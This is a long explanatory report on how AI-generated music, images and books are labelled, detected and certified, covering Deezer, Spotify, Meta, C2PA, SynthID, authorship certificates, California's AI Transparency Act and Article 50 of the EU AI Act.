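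A musician's working files are much better evidence than fame. A teenager who has just recorded a first song at home has no interviews or concerts to show, but may well have discarded takes of the chorus. A fair appeals process would accept those files as enough proof. It would also tell the musician which track triggered the tag and what kind of AI use the tag covers, since someone who used AI only to remove background noise may otherwise not know what to dispute.

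Somebody must also have the power to remove the tag. In the forum thread *How does iMusician evaluate and label tracks that use AI*, the musician Hellthoven complains that a streaming platform referred them to their distributor, iMusician, which replied that tagging was up to the platforms. This is one person's account, but it shows how an appeal can go unresolved when one company runs the detector and another deals with the musician.

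Appeals also need to be quick, because a new song may lose its best chance of finding an audience while an appeal is pending. People could review nine mistaken tags a day by hand, but uploaders of the other 90,000 flagged tracks could appeal too. That is a good reason to ask for working files before a person reviews an appeal.

### Spotify's credits and Bandcamp's ban

Spotify relies on self-declaration. When it announced its AI credits in September 2025, it said that labels and distributors would supply the information, which could show whether AI had contributed vocals, instruments or post-production. These credits are more informative than Deezer's single tag and are unlikely to mislabel an honest musician's work. But a fraudster with thousands of generated songs has no reason to fill them in truthfully.

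With credits, listeners also have to check songs one at a time. Spotify has a separate "Verified by Spotify" badge for human artists, but TechRadar notes that the badge doesn't keep AI songs out of the playlists Spotify generates. About 15,000 Spotify users have asked for a switch like Deezer's, according to Digimuziek's *Deezer doet het* (2026).

In January 2026, Bandcamp, an online shop where musicians sell directly to fans, banned music made wholly or substantially by AI, which leaves room for minor uses. It asked users to report suspicious music and reserved the right to remove it on suspicion alone. Customers don't have to find a setting or read credits, but a musician Bandcamp wrongly suspects can lose their shop, which is worse than losing recommendations.

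Of the three services, Spotify does the least for someone who wants to avoid AI music. Bandcamp's rule excludes most of it in principle, but depends on users and staff recognising AI songs, which most people in Deezer's survey misjudged. Deezer has a better way to find these songs and already keeps the ones it finds out of recommendations. Once its switch works, listeners will be able to avoid nearly all music from the generators its detector can recognise. Neither service can do the same for listeners who object to AI-written songs, because a human band's recording of one contains nothing for a detector to find.

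## Image platforms: labels drawn from marks inside the file

Deezer analyses the sound of a song to tell whether AI made it. Social networks and picture-sharing sites mostly look for machine-readable marks, which are easier to find and are left in the file by an AI tool or editing program. Such a mark can record what the tool did, which no detector can work out from the picture alone. But when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began using these marks to label pictures, photographers complained that it was labelling their photographs as AI.

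### "Made with AI"

Meta's labels grew out of a dispute over a clip of President Biden, edited to suggest inappropriate behaviour, that a Facebook user posted in May 2023. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because nobody had altered it with AI. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board recommended labelling misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

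In 2024 Meta began labelling pictures "Made with AI" if their files carried a standard AI mark. The photographer Peter Yan found the label on his picture of Mount Fuji, although he hadn't declared any AI use. Creative Bloq reports that he had cleaned up the photograph with Photoshop's generative AI. Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* reports that PetaPixel, a photography site, found in a test that using Photoshop's generative fill on a "tiny speck" was enough to get a picture labelled.

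Photoshop had accurately recorded the AI edit in the file's metadata, and Meta's software had read that record. But the "Made with AI" label was untrue, because viewers would take it to mean that AI had made the picture.

IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of codes that can be put in an image file to show where the picture came from. One code is for pictures that AI generated, and another is for pictures that combine AI-generated parts with other material. Neither code records how much of the picture AI supplied, so a photograph with one speck retouched by AI can carry the same code as a painting of a lighthouse with an AI-generated sky.

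In July 2024 Meta changed the label's wording to "AI info", and it later began to treat AI-created and AI-modified pictures differently. Under Meta's current published rules, a post gets a visible "AI info" label if its marks show that AI created the content. If they show only that AI modified it, viewers have to open the post's menu to find out. People who post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio may have to label it themselves, but Meta doesn't require this for still images. In 2026 Instagram added an "AI creator" label for whole accounts. It is optional, and choosing it doesn't change how Instagram recommends the account's posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Unveils New 'AI Creator' Account Label*.

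The new rule is fair to Yan, whose cleaned-up photograph would no longer get a visible label. It is less helpful to someone who wants to avoid all AI imagery, because a photograph with its whole background replaced would presumably count as modified too. Meta can't distinguish removing a speck from replacing a background by these codes alone. YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) reports that several platforms still flag work by people who pride themselves on not using AI, some of whom call the badge a "scarlet letter".

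### A signed record in the file

Many AI tools and editing programs write their marks in a format called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that designed it. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the coalition. The public name for the marks is Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, defines the parts of the record. For a lighthouse that an illustrator makes with an image generator, they work as follows:

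1. The generator writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. One might be that this program created the picture on a certain date using a trained AI model.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the picture, a number of fixed length that depends on all the data it covers. SHA-256, a standard method, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results (about 10⁷⁷), so two different pictures will practically never share one. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash.
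3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a *claim*, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that belongs to the signer.
4. It bundles the assertions, the claim and the signature into a *manifest*, and usually stores this inside the picture file.
5. A platform that receives the file calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature with a public key that matches the private one, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

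If someone has changed the picture or the assertions since the signing, the numbers no longer match and the check fails.

If the illustrator now repaints the rocks in an editing program that supports the standard, the program adds a second manifest that records her changes and lists the original as an ingredient. Anyone who reads both manifests can see that she reworked a generated picture, which is more than a yes-or-no label could show. Platforms omit most of this detail when they turn the record into a badge.

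A valid signature doesn't prove that the assertions are true, because signers can be wrong or dishonest. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report, notes that a signature protects an inaccurate assertion just as well as an accurate one. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a signature also can't reveal anything that nobody recorded. For example, a camera that photographs a print of an AI picture will correctly record that a camera took the photograph, but not that AI made the picture.

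The checks can also go wrong. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) found that approved checking tools sometimes contradict each other. In one case, a camera had signed an AI image and the manufacturer had revoked the camera's certificate. More than six months later, one tool still reported the signature as valid while another reported it as invalid. The paper also found that records can expire. A picture from the Arizona Secretary of State's office passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

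Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as legal evidence. Someone buying a print for the living room has less to lose, and a missing record is probably a bigger worry for them than a forged one, since records are much easier to delete than to fake.

### A pattern in the pixels

A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The most widely used is Google's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail.

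The system has two parts, both of them neural networks (programs that learn from examples). The encoder, *f*, takes a finished picture *x* and slightly changes its pixels. The decoder, *g*, looks at a picture and judges whether the encoder has marked it. Google trains the two together, and between them it applies a random everyday edit, *τ*, such as cropping, compression or a colour filter. Training looks for the encoder and decoder that make this quantity as small as possible, on average over many pictures and edits:

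*ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), marked) + *ℓ*(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), unmarked), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ *ε*

Here *ℓ* is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing the mark in an edited picture, and the second for finding a mark in a picture that has none. The condition keeps *d*, the visible difference between the original and the marked version, below a small limit *ε*. A looser limit would make the mark easier to find after heavy editing, but people might see it.

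To test whether the watermark was visible, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They wanted to be right only about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. Pictures with little detail to hide a change in, such as logos, pixel art and sparse drawings, are hard to mark well because the mark either shows or breaks easily. Games and illustration use many such pictures, so watermarks may be less reliable there than on photographs.

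The decoder gives each picture a score, and somebody has to decide how high that score must be for the picture to count as marked. Gowal and colleagues compared their system with others at a threshold where one unmarked picture in 1,000 would wrongly count as marked. At that threshold, a site that received a million unmarked pictures a day would mislabel 1,000 of them. A large platform would want a stricter threshold, but it would then miss more marked pictures.

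SynthID can also carry a short message, such as which AI model made the picture, but not a history like the one in a C2PA record. According to the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, Google's tools add the watermark to content they have generated or altered. A photograph that someone has only retouched with AI can therefore carry it too, which is the same problem Meta had.

The two kinds of mark complement each other, since metadata holds more detail and a watermark lasts longer. In May, OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that its images would carry the SynthID watermark as well as C2PA metadata. It added the watermark to audio in July. Tarre (2026) reports in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* that Google had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos.

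### Why an unmarked picture may still be AI-made

A screenshot of an AI picture is a new file without the old one's metadata. Resizing a picture or saving it in another format can also destroy the metadata. Watermarks survive more of these changes, but compression, cropping and added noise can weaken them until the decoder no longer finds them.

Platforms themselves remove many of these marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the AI files from their upload test, the surviving marks were mostly those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could find. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. If someone saves an AI picture from a social network and uploads it to a print shop, the file will often have no readable record that AI made it.

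Other pictures never had a durable mark. Of the 17 files in that test, only four had a SynthID watermark the researchers could detect. The two files from the generator Luma had only a visible logo. Older AI pictures may have been made before generators added marks.

OpenAI offers a public tool that checks pictures for its marks, but warns that if the tool finds none, the picture may still have come from OpenAI. Most human work has no mark either. If a painter scans a watercolour on an old scanner, the file has no signed history, and neither does a screenshot of an AI picture. C2PA's FAQ answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials.

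Some companies are instead trying to provide evidence that an image came from a camera. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs the pictures it takes, and Meta plans to label camera-captured images on Instagram, according to a summary of a Google announcement on daily.dev. This could help people find photographs, but it would not help painters.

### What platforms label when the marks are there

In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested five platforms by uploading 516 posts of AI-generated content with the marks intact and counting the labels. The platforms correctly labelled 169 posts, about a third. Pinterest did best, with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

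In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their test in September with a wider range of tools but far fewer files.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
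| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

IPTC concluded from the results that the March failures happened because platforms couldn't read every generator's marks. Meta's generator wrote its mark in the older IPTC metadata, while Google and OpenAI put theirs in C2PA manifests. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the older format, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both formats but couldn't interpret Google's version of C2PA. Each platform could recognise two of the three companies' marks, which would explain why both scored 67%. Instagram seemed to read only the older format. IPTC advises AI companies to write the mark in both formats.

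Instagram has probably fixed this since. In September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies in the March test. Other results got worse. YouTube, for example, labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September. The percentages in the last column are rough because there were so few files, and a platform that can read a mark this month may not be able to read next month's version.

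These tests also make the platforms look better at labelling than they are, because the files went straight from the generator to the upload page, while ordinary posts have often passed through several apps first. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 existing posts by hand and judged that 141 contained AI-generated or 3D-rendered material. Of these, 58% had a platform label or some other visible notice. The real share is probably lower, since a fifth of the 500 posts came from searches for terms such as "madewithai", where labels were more common. The researchers could also count only the AI posts they recognised. In an earlier study of search results, AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI imagery on TikTok and 23% of that on Instagram, though the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

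Many labels are also hidden in the description. In the larger collection of 10,722 posts from which Rijsbosch and colleagues drew their 500, viewers could see only 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's without opening it. YouTube deliberately shows a prominent label on photorealistic AI videos and puts the notice for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered ones in the expanded description. That suits a label meant to counter deception, but a parent who doesn't want a child to watch AI-generated cartoons gets the less visible notice.

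YouTube also began using its own detection system in May 2026. Creators can remove labels applied by this system, but not labels based on more reliable evidence, such as a mark in the file. This distinction is sensible, although it lets creators hide AI use by removing the detection system's correct labels.

### Settings that show less AI imagery

A few sites let people use the labels to avoid AI work. Pixiv and DeviantArt rely mainly on what artists declare when they upload a picture. Pixiv's setting hides declared AI work from search results, and DeviantArt's suppresses it while people browse. Both settings leave pictures with minor AI parts visible, because neither site requires a label for them.

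Pinterest reads metadata and also runs classifiers, which look for signs of AI in the picture itself, as *Governance of AI-Generated Content* reports, so it doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. People can then ask to "see fewer" AI pictures, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*. TikTok's setting can also use more than creators' own labels.

None of the audits measured what these settings do to a feed. A writer for The Verge tried the ones on DeviantArt and Pinterest and still saw many posts that looked AI-made, according to a summary by AI Directory. One person's impression is weak evidence, but the labelling rates suggest it is about right. Suppose 30 of 100 pictures in a Pinterest feed are AI-made, and Pinterest recognises 67% of them, as it did in March. Even a setting that hid every recognised picture would remove only 20, and ten of the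 remaining 80, or one in eight, would be AI-made. Pinterest might do worse on pictures that have lost their marks, or better if its classifiers have improved.

The Verge also asked Meta, Google, TikTok and Spotify whether they planned to let people filter out labelled content. TikTok and Spotify didn't reply, Google had nothing to share, and Meta gave no comment that the writer could quote.

The platforms have one good reason to be cautious about filters. If Instagram had offered one in early 2024, Peter Yan's picture of Mount Fuji would have been hidden from everyone who used the filter. But Meta already separates pictures that AI created from pictures that AI modified, so it could offer a filter that hides the first group and let people decide whether to hide the second too.

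### California's AI Transparency Act

Marks often fail because an AI company doesn't add them, a platform doesn't read them, or a platform deletes them. California's AI Transparency Act, which the state passed in 2024 and amended in October 2025, addresses all three problems. David Evan Harris, who helped write it, told Indicator that the March audit confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously".

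The duties for AI companies took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day the EU's own marking duty began to apply. They cover generators with more than a million monthly users. The company must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio its system creates or alters. Where feasible, the mark must include the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The company must also offer a free public tool that can find the mark, and let users choose whether to add a visible notice.

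From 1 January 2027, social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must check what they distribute for provenance data in a widely adopted standard format. If the data reliably show that AI generated or substantially altered something, or that a camera captured it, the platform must tell users and let them inspect the record. It must not knowingly strip the data if it is technically feasible to keep them. From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly provide ones that leave out the required marks. From 2028, manufacturers must give owners of new cameras and phones the option of marking what they capture.

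This should help most with the failures the audits found, such as platforms that read one standard format and ignore another. "Substantially altered" is also a better threshold than Meta's first one, since retouching a speck would hardly qualify. But a screenshot still won't carry the original image's metadata, and platforms don't have to look for AI content that has no mark. The act also leaves out text and code.

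It also does not require a filter. A platform that complies will know which of its pictures have a readable AI mark, and that is most of what it needs to build a filter, but it can still leave people to check the pictures one at a time.

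## Books: certificates for human authorship

California's law doesn't cover text, and printed novels have no metadata for a shop to read. Writers' organisations in the United States and Britain have campaigned for labels on AI-generated books, with little success so far. In the meantime, they have started to label books written by people with certificates of human authorship. Neither AI-generated books nor most human-written ones carry a certificate.

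### A promise backed by a contract

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced its "Human Authored" mark for members in January 2025. In March 2026 it opened the scheme to anyone with a book published in the United States. The author registers the title, signs a licence agreement and receives a numbered mark to print on the cover or copyright page. Non-members pay $10 a title and must prove their identity. The Guild's *Human Authored Certification* page links to a database that readers can search by title, author or number.

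The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows only a very small amount of AI-generated text. Authors may accept AI corrections to spelling, grammar and single words, but may not have AI rewrite whole sentences. AI may also compile the index, suggest a title and help with outlining, though only at a "very high level". Using it to develop characters or plot goes against the spirit of the scheme. Suppose a novelist gets his murderer and motive from a chatbot, then writes every sentence himself. Amazon would class his book as AI-assisted and not require him to declare it. The book also seems to meet the Guild's definition, which covers only the text, but the Guild would prefer that he not apply for certification.

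The Guild knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text, so it relies on its licence agreement with authors instead of checking manuscripts. An author who certifies AI-generated text breaches the licence, infringes a trademark and may be committing consumer fraud. The Guild also limits how many new titles one person can register in a year, and asks authors and readers to report misuse.

Britain's Society of Authors launched a sister scheme for its members in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that more than 1,400 authors had joined by September and registered over 2,000 books. The Writers' Union of Canada started its own scheme in late November. Even 20,000 certified books, about ten times Britain's total, would be a tiny share of the millions on sale, so a reader who bought only certified books would miss nearly all the books people have written.

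### Checking the drafts

Publishers can apply to Books by People, a British company, to have their titles certified. They pay a membership fee based on their turnover and the number of titles they want to certify. As evidence for each title, the company reviews an account of how the author created the book, the manuscript's history and what it calls "signature analysis". Its definition, quoted in Rare Book Monthly, requires structure, voice and character development to come from the author, and allows AI to help with spelling or formatting but not to generate or rewrite meaningful content.

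Co-founder Esme Dennys told Publishers Weekly (2025) that the company had rejected automated detection software because it is too easy to fool and makes mistakes. Drafts are better evidence than the finished prose, since most novels go through false starts and deleted chapters. Checking drafts makes lying more work, but an author could still ask a chatbot for a rough first draft and several rounds of revisions.

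The scheme has barely begun. Five publishers had joined by October, and the first marked books were due by the end of the year, according to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026), a report from Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社). Britain's Intellectual Property Office has registered the mark and approved its rules but doesn't check individual books. The company's public summary of the process lists no penalty for false evidence, though the owner of a certification mark can normally withdraw permission to use it.

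Publishers can include a book's certification in the data they send to retailers. This could matter more than the stamp itself, because online shops could then let customers search for certified books. The Guild's database is less convenient because readers have to leave the shop to use it.

### What Amazon knows

Self-publishing authors have had to declare AI-generated content to Amazon since September 2023, but shoppers can't see these declarations, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, the September 2026 study of Amazon reviews. Mary Rasenberger, the chief executive of the Authors Guild, told the publishing commentator Jane Friedman that the Guild had tried to persuade Amazon to publish them, but as of March 2026 Amazon still refused (*My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*).

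Secrecy probably makes some authors more honest, because a declaration that readers never see can't put them off. If Amazon began to show the answers, it could quickly build a filter, but authors would then have the same reason to hide AI use as game developers on Steam. Many authors already tell readers nothing about their AI use. The reviews study cites research by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran a detector on 14,419 self-published genre novels. Books in which it found substantial amounts of AI text sold on a commercial scale and ranked near the top, and none of them disclosed AI use.

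### What makes readers suspicious

Without a label, readers have to judge for themselves whether AI wrote a book. The researcher Victor Dibia collected reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers in eight categories, from gardening to computer security, between 28 February and 7 March 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* focuses on the 863 reviews that gave one to three stars. An AI model scored each review from 1 to 10 for how prominently the reviewer expressed suspicion of AI authorship, and a score of 5 or more counted as suspicion. Dibia read all 38 reviews that reached this threshold and 12 others without seeing the scores, and disagreed with the model about one.

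Those 38 reviews are 4.4% of the total. Suspicion was much more common in reviews of books about generative AI (13 of 37) than in reviews of books about gardening (8 of 141) or American history (1 of 130). Three titles account for all 13. Dibia sampled unfavourable reviews, and the ones that other customers had found most helpful, so the share of all readers who suspect AI is probably much lower.

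On closer reading, two of the 38 reviews did not accuse AI. In the other 36, the main reason for suspicion was most often the prose style (8 reviews), shallow content (7) or nothing in particular (7). Only seven relied mainly on relatively concrete evidence, such as strange pictures in a colouring book or an author who didn't seem to exist. Readers were also more likely to suspect AI when a book was about AI. They did so in 13.0% of the reviews that complained strongly of shallow content in books about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% of such reviews for books on gardening, history and self-help. Some of the extra suspicion may be justified, because books about AI may be more often AI-generated.

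At least two of the accusations were false. In 2024 a reviewer wrote that most of a book published in 2018 was AI-generated. In 2025 another complained that a 2019 book read as if its author had copied it from ChatGPT, which didn't exist until late 2022. Those authors can point to the publication dates in their defence, but someone who faces the same accusation over a new book can't, and a certificate might help.

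Suspicion of AI use didn't seem to hurt sales much. Suspected books ranked no lower on the bestseller lists than the others, and one self-published guide kept an average of 4.1 stars although nine of its 18 critical reviewers suspected AI. But every book in the sample was already a bestseller, so the study can't show how many other books suspicion kept off the lists.

### Why detectors can't settle it

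A text detector usually has only the words to analyse, with nothing like the row of spikes that a music generator leaves. How well it works depends heavily on how someone produced the text, and a person willing to give a model extra training could evade it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites an experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues in which leading detectors flagged 97% of literary prose from a model that had only been prompted, but 3% when the model had first had extra training on a particular author's books.

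This is a problem for certificates that depend on detectors. Friedman describes one called Verify My Writing, which runs a manuscript through the detector Pangram and offers a "certified human written" seal for a score of at least 95 out of 100. The novelist Talena Winters, in *All Art Is Human Art, Part 3*, reports that Pangram scored three fully AI-assisted novels by another writer as 100% human. In her own test, removing a single word from a passage that mixed human and AI writing changed its score from 100% AI to 100% human. These are anecdotes and give no error rate, but a seal is weak evidence of human authorship if removing one word can change the result.

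Wrongly flagging human writing as AI does more harm than missing AI text. Winters cites a 2023 Stanford study in which detectors wrongly flagged 61% of texts by people writing in their second language. Detectors have changed since then, and Pangram's chief executive says the company leans towards missing AI text to avoid accusing human writers. But as with songs, even a low error rate can make a large share of accusations false where AI text is rare.

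Winters also describes an author whose character art the crowdfunding site Kickstarter flagged as AI-generated, although she had proof that a human illustrator had made it. A support worker told her to tick the box for AI anyway and explain in the text that the art was human-made. After much distress, she reached someone who could dismiss the flag. The case concerned pictures, but it shows how a detector's mistake can put pressure on an honest person to make a false declaration.

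Winters reports that one debut author lost a $2.4 million publishing deal after being accused of using AI. The accusation is still disputed, and the text alone is unlikely to settle it.

### Could voluntary certificates be enough?

An old economic argument holds that buyers don't need compulsory labels, because sellers with the best products will volunteer the information and buyers will infer that sellers who stay silent have worse ones. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

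Suppose that Ruth wrote her novel alone, Omar reworked a chatbot's draft, and Kit generated hers from one prompt. Readers who knew this would pay 10 for Ruth's book, 6 for Omar's and 2 for Kit's. Without labels they can't tell the books apart, so they pay the average, which is 6. If proof is free and nobody can fake it, the market changes as follows:

1. Ruth proves how she wrote her book and sells it for 10, a gain of 4.
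2. Readers know that neither unlabelled book is Ruth's, so they pay the average of 6 and 2, which is 4.
3. Omar now gains 2 by proving that his book is worth 6.
4. Kit's is the only unlabelled book left. It sells for 2, and she has nothing to gain from proving what readers have worked out.

Nobody had to put an AI label on Kit's book. But the existing certificates couldn't produce this result, because they mark only books that people wrote. Omar's book doesn't qualify, so the process would stop after the second step. His book and Kit's would each sell for 4, which is 2 less than his is worth and 2 more than hers is worth. Omar could use a certificate only if it showed how much of a book AI wrote.

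Proof also has a cost, so an author certifies only if *v* − *c* > *m*, where *v* is what informed readers would pay, *c* is the cost of proof per copy sold, and *m* is the current price of an unlabelled book. The table assumes that Omar could get a certificate for his kind of book.

| Cost of proof per copy | Who certifies | Price of an unlabelled book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ruth and Omar | 2 |
| 1 | Ruth and Omar | 2 |
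| 3 | Ruth | 4 |
| 5 | Nobody | 6 |

If certification cost 3, Omar would keep only 3 from a certified sale, less than the 4 he gets by staying silent. If it cost 5, Ruth would keep 5 instead of 6 and would never start. The Guild's $10 fee comes to a fifth of a cent per copy for a book that sells 5,000 copies, but 50 cents per copy for one that sells 20. Keeping and submitting years of drafts is a bigger burden than the fee, mostly because of the time it takes.

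Easy lying undermines certificates more than difficult proof does. Suppose a certificate requires only a signature, and both Ruth and Kit sign, though Kit is lying. Once readers realise that a certified book may be worth either 10 or 2, they will pay 6, the same price Ruth got before certificates existed.

Whether Kit signs depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Rasenberger believes that most authors are honest and that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If, to use invented numbers, a false certificate added $3,000 to a book's earnings and the chance of a successful lawsuit were 1%, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 for lying to lose money on average. A penalty that large might deter an author who could lose a house, but it would do little to deter a scammer whom nobody can find, which is why the Guild checks identities.

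Friedman worries less about scammers than about established authors who convince themselves that their use of AI is acceptable. After talking to small presses, she guessed that between a quarter and half of nonfiction works already contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. If she's right, many authors could break the Guild's promise despite signing it in something close to good faith.

The argument also depends on readers noticing certificates and drawing conclusions from their absence. Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books earn more, and in the experiments on fiction, a human byline raised ratings more clearly than it raised the amount readers would pay. So few books are certified that a reader who assumed all the others were AI-generated would usually be wrong. Readers can't yet learn much from a missing certificate, so voluntary certificates can't replace a declaration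 from the people who did use AI.

### The burden on honest authors

If certificates became common enough for the economic argument to work, readers would suspect authors without one of using AI. Kit would deserve that suspicion, but a human author who had never heard of the scheme, or had thrown away her drafts, would also sell at Kit's price. Friedman quotes a writer who wondered whether people would assume that every unmarked book in a shop was written by AI, and whether libraries would have to mark the books already on their shelves.

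Even authors who want a certificate may find it hard to sign honestly. A commenter on Friedman's article imagined a manuscript that had taken years, and asked whether AI had fixed a sentence in the third draft or the first editor had used it. The Guild's contract seems to allow for this uncertainty, since Rasenberger says that authors are liable for registering a book they know contains AI-generated text. The Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* predicts that writers will document their creative process for inspection, or leave in odd imperfections to seem human. Winters argues that no amount of documentation can prove that an author didn't use AI, because someone could have faked it.

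More broadly, Winters objects that labels divide artists who need each other's support. She mainly criticises compulsory AI labels and detectors, which she says invite harassment and can force disabled writers to explain why they need AI. But certificates also divide authors. The Leiden Law Blog compares them to the controlled names of French wines, which indicate where a product came from but also suggest that it is superior. Friedman thinks authors may want a certificate because they are angry and insecure about a changing market.

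The Authors Guild replies that its members asked for the mark and that its use is voluntary. Rasenberger agrees that labelling AI-generated books would be better, and says the Guild is still pressing for that. The Guild adds that publishers already rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, a Canadian organiser writing as The Book (and Bird) Room (2026) is impatient with critics who demand absolute proof and run other people's books through detectors, and would prefer to spend the time reading.

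The comparison with publishing contracts is only partly fair, because a publisher has a lawyer and a named author to sue, while a reader who bought one misleadingly labelled paperback has lost perhaps $15 and is unlikely to go to court. Readers therefore depend on the Guild to enforce the promise, and the Guild says a single lawsuit costs at least six figures.

A voluntary certificate is easier to defend against the charge of dividing people than a compulsory badge, at least while most human authors go without one. It still offers nothing to a writer like Winters, who has ADHD and used AI extensively to organise earlier essays in her series. Giving her the mark would mislead the readers who look for it. She doesn't object to telling people what she used if it's her choice. When she uploads songs she wrote and produced herself, she would like an easy way to say that the voice is AI, so that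 listeners don't credit her with singing she can't do.

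## The European Union: what Article 50 of the AI Act requires of art and software

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, lets a publisher sell a novel without telling readers that a chatbot wrote it, but requires the company that supplies the chatbot to put a hidden mark in the text. The article is mainly meant to protect people from deception, fraud and impersonation, so it does more about realistic fakes than about art and software.

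### Hidden marks and visible labels

Companies that supply generative AI systems in the EU, which the Act calls providers, must put machine-readable marks in the sound, pictures, video and text that their systems produce, whether or not the result looks realistic. They must also give people a means of detecting the marks. The lighthouse picture with a generated sky needs a mark too, because content that mixes human and AI work counts as synthetic under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

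The Act makes deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, responsible for visible labels. They must label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics, health or the environment. The Act defines a deepfake as an AI-generated or altered picture, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission takes "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic portrait of somebody who never lived can be a deepfake.

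The label describes how a work was made, but it is required only if the content could deceive people, so much AI-made work is never labelled.

Shops and platforms that only distribute other people's work have neither duty. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content, but a bookshop or game store can ignore the marks. California, by contrast, will require large platforms to check for marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the very largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and prominent labels are one measure they may choose.

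Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to start marking, but deployers got no extra time for visible labels. Nobody has to retroactively label pictures or recordings from before 2 August. Older AI text needs a label only if the duty covers it and it is published after that date.

A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million, while a one-person news site with a turnover of €50,000 risks at most €1,500.

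### The code of practice and the guidelines

The Act requires marks to be effective and reliable but doesn't specify a technique. Companies can find techniques in a voluntary code of practice, published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, and more than 187 participants from industry, universities, campaign groups, rightsholders and governments contributed, according to the European Commission's introduction to the code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate. If a company signs the code, regulators will mainly check whether it follows it. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more questions.

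The Commission's guidelines followed on 20 July and explain how it interprets the Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) calls for two layers of marking in pictures, sound and video: signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs neither. Providers must normally let the public use their detection tools for free.

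As an exception for text, a provider may restrict the tool that reads watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because text watermarks are less reliable and could give misleading results. The restriction should end once better methods exist. Until then, a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a novel may have no way to check, even if the text is watermarked.

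The code makes detectors that work without a mark, like Deezer's, optional. Bontcheva and colleagues report that such detectors were not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements. They were assessing all media together, and Deezer's published error rates suggest that music may be an exception.

The code offers a free EU icon for visible labels, built around the capital letters "AI". One version adds the word "generated" and another adds "modified". The versions with words were clearer in user tests. A third, plain version, which was not in the March draft, lets publishers add their own explanation. It could suit a generated picture that a person then repainted, but only if publishers add that explanation.

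### What the duties leave out

The Act's marking duty covers "text content" and doesn't mention programs. The Commission excluded source code in its guidelines. It reasons that the duty exists to help people distinguish AI-generated content and avoid deception, so it doesn't target material that people aren't meant to interpret, check or act on. Source code is meant for a computer to run. The exclusion can even cover the comments that programmers write for one another, if they are an integral part of the code.

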